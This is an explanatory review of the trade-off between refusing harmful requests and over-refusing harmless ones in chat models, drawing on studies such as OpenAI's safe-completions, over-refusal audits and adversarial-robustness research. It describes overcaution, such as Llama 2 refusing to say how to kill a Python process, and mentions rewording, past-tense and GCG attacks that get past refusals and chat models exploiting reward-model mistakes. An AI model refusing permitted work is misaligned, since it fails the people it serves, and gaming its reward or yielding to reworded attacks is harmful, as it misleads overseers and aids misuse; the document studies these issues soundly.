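Suppose 1,000 people send the same prompt, and 10% of them mean harm. A model that always answers helps 100 people do harm, while one that always refuses turns away 900 people who had good reasons to ask. Answering half the time at random helps 50 people do harm and turns away 450 who had good reasons. More training data or computation can't improve on these results, because both groups send identical input. The conflict is stricter than in Tsipras's weak-feature task, where the classes look alike only after an attack.

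The better choice depends on how bad each mistake is. If helping one harmful user is c times as bad as refusing one harmless user, the model should refuse when 100c is greater than 900, or when c is above 9. A developer might well set c below 9 for a question about locks and far above 9 for a question about growing a dangerous virus.

Now suppose there are three such prompts, each sent by 1,000 people, and the shares who mean harm are 1%, 10% and 50%.

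| Prompts the model refuses | Harmless users refused | Harmful users helped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 610 |
| The 50% prompt | 500 | 110 |
| The 50% and 10% prompts | 1,400 | 10 |
| All three | 2,390 | 0 |

Accepting the first 500 wrongful refusals prevents 500 harmful answers, accepting the next 900 prevents 100 more, and accepting the last 990 prevents another 10. Zhang's TRADES sweep had similar diminishing returns, but a better training method could achieve more robustness for the same loss of accuracy. If a model sees only the text and can only answer or refuse, it cannot prevent more harmful answers than this with the same number of wrongful refusals.

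The numbers are invented, and real requests rarely match word for word. But users who intend harm can choose wording that sounds harmless. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked the company's o3 model for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition from a distance, in two wordings. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering problem and refused when it sounded slightly more like a plan.

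The wording of a request is therefore much like a non-robust feature. It helps to predict what the user intends, but an attacker can change it freely. If developers train a model to ignore the wording, the model has to treat the locksmith and the burglar alike. So the case for an inherent trade-off is stronger for chat models than for image classifiers, as long as the model can only answer or refuse.

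### Grading the answer instead of the request

A chat model can also give a partial answer, one that is general and leaves out the details needed to do harm. Suppose this gives a harmless user 60% of the value of a full answer and a harmful user 5% of the help. The table shows the results for the 1,000 people who sent the first prompt.

| Reply | Value to harmless users | Help to harmful users |
|---|---|---|
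| Full answer | 900 | 100 |
| General answer | 540 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If help to harmful users counts c times as heavily as value to harmless users, the general answer is the best of the three options when c is between about 3.8 and 108. Some of the trade-off remains, because harmless users still lose 40% of the value. Image classifiers have no comparable option, since no label is partly right for both a deer and a dog.

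OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers, which it calls safe-completions. The training has two stages.

1. Show a reasoning model a request together with the written safety policy for that subject. Have it choose between a direct answer, a general answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Discard unsafe replies, and train the model to produce the rest without seeing the policy.
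2. Continue with reinforcement learning. Score each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and use the product as the reward:

$$r = h\cdot s .$$

The helpfulness score also gives credit for safe alternatives and well-explained refusals. The product of h and s is 0 for a dangerous answer, because s is 0, and low for a bare refusal, because h is low. A general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 scores 0.6. But an answer with a minor violation can score slightly higher if it is more helpful. For example, h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 give 0.63.

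Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse and the other to give safe-completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had another model grade the replies. Safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's replies were 9 points safer when intent was unclear and 10 points safer on malicious prompts, but the two models differ in many other ways.

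People then judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The second row of the table leaves out ties.

| | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, the two matched models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

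These results, all from OpenAI's own tests, are good evidence that the all-or-nothing choice caused some of the loss, but weaker evidence about how much harmless users gained. In the matched comparison on ChatGPT prompts, helpfulness rose only slightly when the request was harmless or its intent unclear, and by more than a point when it was malicious. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that offers only safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point on malicious prompts just by refusing more informatively. The safe-completion model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor, which would fit a reward that tolerates small violations.

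### Refusing what only sounds dangerous

Much over-refusal has nothing to do with hidden intentions. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, in which Llama 2 was asked how to kill a Python process and replied that it couldn't help harm any living being. Killing a process is how programmers stop a program that has frozen. A programmer can tell from the text alone that the request is harmless, so there is no conflict in the data. The model has learned to refuse too wide a range of requests around the harmful ones, much as adversarial training can teach an image network to keep its answer even after what the picture shows has changed.

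Words that refer to groups of people can trigger the same mistake. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. Other models were too lenient with attacks on less prominent groups. Airavata, an Indian model, gave harmful replies to 8.99% of hateful prompts about mental disability. A developer can't correct both problems by making a model stricter or more lenient overall.

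In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of over-refusal in the activations of three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters.

1. Record the activations in every layer for 100 malicious prompts and 100 ordinary ones.
2. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the activations.
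3. Apply the probe to 100 harmless prompts of the kind that models tend to refuse.

The probe separated malicious prompts from ordinary ones well, but classed the over-refused prompts as malicious. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also translated Llama 3's activations into the words they made most likely. Ordinary prompts produced words like "sure", malicious ones produced words like "sorry", and over-refused prompts produced both.

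They conclude that the models can't properly distinguish over-refused prompts from malicious ones, but the probe is weak evidence for that. They had removed from the ordinary group every prompt that might provoke a refusal, so the probe was trained without any harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It may have learned to detect dangerous-sounding language, which would separate its two training groups as well as detecting malice would.

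Their remedy does better than this conclusion would suggest. It builds on earlier methods that push a model's activations on harmful exchanges away from their original values. Those methods treat all harmful prompts alike, while the new one gives less weight to harmful prompts that resemble over-refused ones:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\cos(h_i,\bar h)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\cos(h_j,\bar h)/T}} .$$

Here hᵢ is the model's activation for harmful prompt i, h̄ is the average activation for over-refused prompts, and the cosine measures how similar they are. A lower T makes similarity matter more. With T = 0.2, two harmful prompts with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 would get weights of 12% and 88%. Wang, Ye and colleagues similarly eased training on borderline images. The method also inserts the start of a harmful reply before each refusal in the training data, so that the model learns to refuse with more context.

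The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Attack success is averaged over prepared and automated attacks, and over-refusal over three sets of harmless prompts.

| Added safety training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 40.3% |
| CB | 7.5% | 45.2% |
| RB | 5.5% | 76.0% |
| DPO | 5.2% | 55.9% |
| NPO | 2.6% | 89.8% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 8.6% | 25.4% |

The method made Llama 3 both safer and less likely to refuse harmless prompts, so the original model was refusing more than it needed to for its level of safety. Part of the improvement may be specific to the tests, since one of the three over-refusal test sets came from the same source as the training prompts. Over-refusal also fell from 44.4% to 24.8% on a second set, but it rose by a point on the third. Of the other two models, Mistral became much safer but its over-refusal rate rose from 13.5% to 21.0%,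 and Qwen barely changed on either measure.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, think that a model's reasoning before it answers is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They think this is why reasoning often fails to help the model recognize that a dangerous-sounding request is harmless. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models. The models' reasoning rarely covered how someone might carry out a harmful request, and when it did, the final answer tended to be harmful.

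Kim and Kumar therefore rewarded the two parts of a response separately. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful ideas, up to a cap, and the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. When both parts shared one combined reward, the reasoning became more and more harmful even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts got worse.

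SEAR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attack and willingness to answer borderline prompts. The same base model scored 0.892 when it was rewarded only for safe answers. The measure is a quadratic mean, which favours lopsided results. A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would score 0.71, compared with 0.5 on a plain average. The gain is modest, and it doesn't prove that SEAR uses its harmful reasoning to interpret ambiguous requests. A developer would also have to hide that reasoning from users.

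A developer who wants to reduce over-refusal needs to know how much of it comes from each cause. People could sort refused prompts into those that are clearly harmless from the text and those where the risk of answering depends on who is asking. Bartoldson's raters similarly separated attacked photographs that people could still recognize from those they couldn't. Better training could remove refusals of the first kind, while the second kind calls for partial answers or more information about the user.

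### A flat pattern across 21 models

If making a model safer always made it less useful, models that refuse more harmless prompts should give fewer harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas tested this on 21 open-weight models. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts (over-refusal) and how often it gave unsafe replies to toxic ones (harmful compliance). Their main comparison uses OR-Bench, a large set of prompts near the boundary between harmless and toxic.

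| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, although their full results list a Mistral model at 0.04%. They conclude that the two failures don't trade off predictably.

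Every developer could face a trade-off even if the pattern across different developers' models is flat. Suppose developer A has better training methods than developer B, and each releases a lenient model and a strict one.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 1% | 5% |
| A, strict | 5% | 1% |
| B, lenient | 5% | 9% |
| B, strict | 9% | 5% |

Each developer has to accept four points of over-refusal to remove four points of harmful compliance. But across the four models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance is exactly zero, because the difference in skill between developers hides the trade-off. Image networks are similar. Bartoldson's network beats Mądry's on both standard and robust accuracy, but raising the TRADES weight on one network in Zhang's sweep lowered its standard accuracy.

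The Llama 3 table above holds the starting model fixed and varies only the safety training. Across the original model and all seven earlier methods that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested on it, attack success and over-refusal correlate at about −0.87. Their attack tests differ from the toxic prompts in the audit, so the two correlations aren't strictly comparable, but there is clearly a trade-off within one model.

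The near-zero figure also depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation across the other 20 models is about −0.40, which chance alone would produce about 8% of the time. Measurement noise may weaken the pattern further. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, whose scores agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). One judge labelled ten times as many replies from Llama 3.1 8B harmful as the other did.

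The audit shows that a model can do well on both measures. Qwen2.5 7B refused fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts and gave almost no harmful replies. Doing well on one measure therefore doesn't require a large loss on the other, at least on this test and against people who don't adapt their requests to the model.

### Remedies that carried over

Some models came to refuse fewer harmless requests from one version to the next without an obvious loss of safety. On OR-Bench, over-refusal fell from 11.12% for Llama 3 8B to 3.67% for Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful compliance was 0.30% for Llama 3 and 0.46% for Llama 3.1, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the older model's wrongful refusals on that test were therefore avoidable, although these figures don't show whether better data or a better objective caused the improvement.

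Several specific remedies for image networks have counterparts in safety training.

| Remedy for image networks | Counterpart for chat models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A separate loss term for unaltered images | Training on ordinary conversations as well as attacks | Stops the model from refusing everything, but R2D2 still refused over half of one set of harmless requests |
| Borrowing a standard network's answers | Keeping replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's | Coalson and Hong reached 1.6% attack success while answering 88.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts |
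| Easier training on borderline images | Less weight on harmful prompts that resemble harmless ones | Improved both measures on Llama 3 but not on two other models |
| Averaging weights | Averaging weights during training | Much better resistance for AdvGame's Qwen model at almost no loss in conversation |
| Combining a robust and a standard network | A separate filter | Anthropic's second system refused 0.05% of real traffic |

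The case for better objectives is fairly strong, because several groups improved safety or usefulness with little loss of the other by changing what they rewarded. The case for more data is weaker. RealSafe-R1's 15,000 examples produced far more over-refusal than AdvChain's 1,000, so adding more examples of refusal can make the problem worse. Data that shows the model where harmful requests end and harmless ones begin seems to help. Similarly, the quality of synthetic images mattered more than their number. However, nobody in these studies measured how over-refusal changes as developers add more borderline examples of the same kind.

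Chat models may also need fewer examples because they have already learned a great deal before safety training begins. Mądry's network had to learn both what a deer looks like and how to resist attacks from the same 50,000 images, while a language model has already been trained on text about locks, viruses and Python. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), models adapted for classification started with only 2,000 ordinary examples. After ten rounds of adversarial training on film reviews, the success rate of an attack stronger than the one used in training had fallen below 20% for larger models and levelled off at about 50% for smaller ones.

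When Howe and colleagues trained models only against random strings, the larger ones also became more resistant to GCG, a different attack, while the smaller ones did not. They suggest that the larger models had learned a general rule, such as ignoring suspicious text at the end of a prompt. This is encouraging, but the largest model had only about a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current systems.

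Fine-tuning a trained model can also damage abilities it already has, a risk that image networks trained from scratch don't face. This happened with Phi-3-mini even when the fine-tuning involved no attacks. A developer who compared only the original and final models would have blamed robustness for a loss that ordinary fine-tuning can cause.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, draw the comparison mainly as a warning about evaluation. They describe an attack in general terms as a search for the largest change in a model's output:

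$$\max_{\tilde x\in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big).$$

For image classifiers, C(x) is the perturbation set and d_out only needs to record whether the label changed. For chat models, researchers have not agreed on how to define either one. An attacker can write anything, and two replies can differ in many ways that may or may not matter for safety.

Without an agreed C(x), there is no single answer to whether the trade-off is inherent. Tsipras's theorem, for example, applies only when ε is large enough. If attackers may only add strings to the end of a text, a classifier could in principle ignore the added string and lose no accuracy. If they may copy a harmless user's exact words, no model limited to answering or refusing can respond correctly to both. Both rules describe real attacks, so one developer could correctly report no trade-off while another correctly reports an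 unavoidable one.

People also disagree about which replies are harmful, while almost everyone agrees on whether an image shows a deer. Schwinn and colleagues point out that HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score may therefore reflect a different policy rather than a weaker defence. Most researchers use a language model to judge the replies, and the result can depend on which model they use.

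Research on chat models most resembles image research in its reliance on weak attacks. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 published defences for earlier kinds of models that later researchers broke. Image researchers could check an attack by letting it change every pixel without limit, because a working attack should then defeat any defence. This check doesn't work for chat models, because automated attacks often fail even against undefended ones. People could still break models by hand when automated attacks failed, sometimes just by putting a request in the past tense. Published figures may therefore overstate how robust chat models are, and so understate how much performance is lost in making them robust, as happened with image classifiers before 2018.

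Such errors may also last longer for language models than they did for images, where third parties corrected them. Attacking a large language model takes more computation and skilled work, so Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer third parties to try. They recommend simpler tests with clear outcomes, such as whether an attacker can make a model reveal a hidden key. They concede that progress on such tests may not protect real systems, which also use filters and monitor users' behaviour.

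They also mention that a chat model's output is easier to check than an image classifier's, which favours the defender. A classifier outputs only a label, which gives a second system little to check, and early attempts to detect attacked images mostly failed. A chat model's reply has a meaning, so a filter can look for harmful content in it however the attacker phrased the request. This is one reason not to expect chat models to repeat the slow and expensive progress of image networks.

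The comparison is also limited because much safety training doesn't involve an attacker. Developers also want models to be honest, admit uncertainty and stay within the tasks people give them. A model can fail at these when the user wants nothing harmful, and the classifier experiments didn't test anything similar.

The trade-off could still affect safety training indirectly. Developers often train a chat model to maximise the score that another model, a reward model, gives its replies. Howe and colleagues note that the chat model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which in effect makes it an attacker. A more robust reward model could prevent this. But if robustness made the reward model less accurate on ordinary replies, the chat model would learn from worse feedback and perform worse, even though the reward model was the one made robust.

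### The temptation to skip costly protection

Even if the causes differ, developers of both kinds of system face similar incentives. Yang and colleagues warned that designers might give up robustness if it always reduced accuracy. A self-driving car encounters ordinary street signs nearly all the time and altered ones very rarely, so a designer who judges classifiers by average performance will prefer the one that is best on ordinary signs.

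On CIFAR-10, Mądry's network lost 7.9 points of standard accuracy but classified 45.8% of attacked images correctly, while the ordinary network classified almost none of them correctly. The robust network therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. Wu's transformer from 2025 has standard accuracy 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary classifier and classifies about 75% of attacked images correctly, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. Most systems probably face attacks less often than that, but these thresholds count all mistakes equally, and a mistake under attack may be far worse than an ordinary one. Attacks may also become more common once attackers learn that a system is easy to fool.

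For chat models, the incentive can be stronger because different people bear the two kinds of loss. A user who gets a needless refusal notices at once and may switch to a competitor, while the victim of a harmful answer may never have used the product. The developer then has a reason to set c, the weight on harmful answers, lower than the public would. This is true whether or not the loss is inherent. Developers who could avoid over-refusal with better training may still choose weaker protection if that training is expensive or slow, so making it cheaper or faster also makes them more likely to use it.
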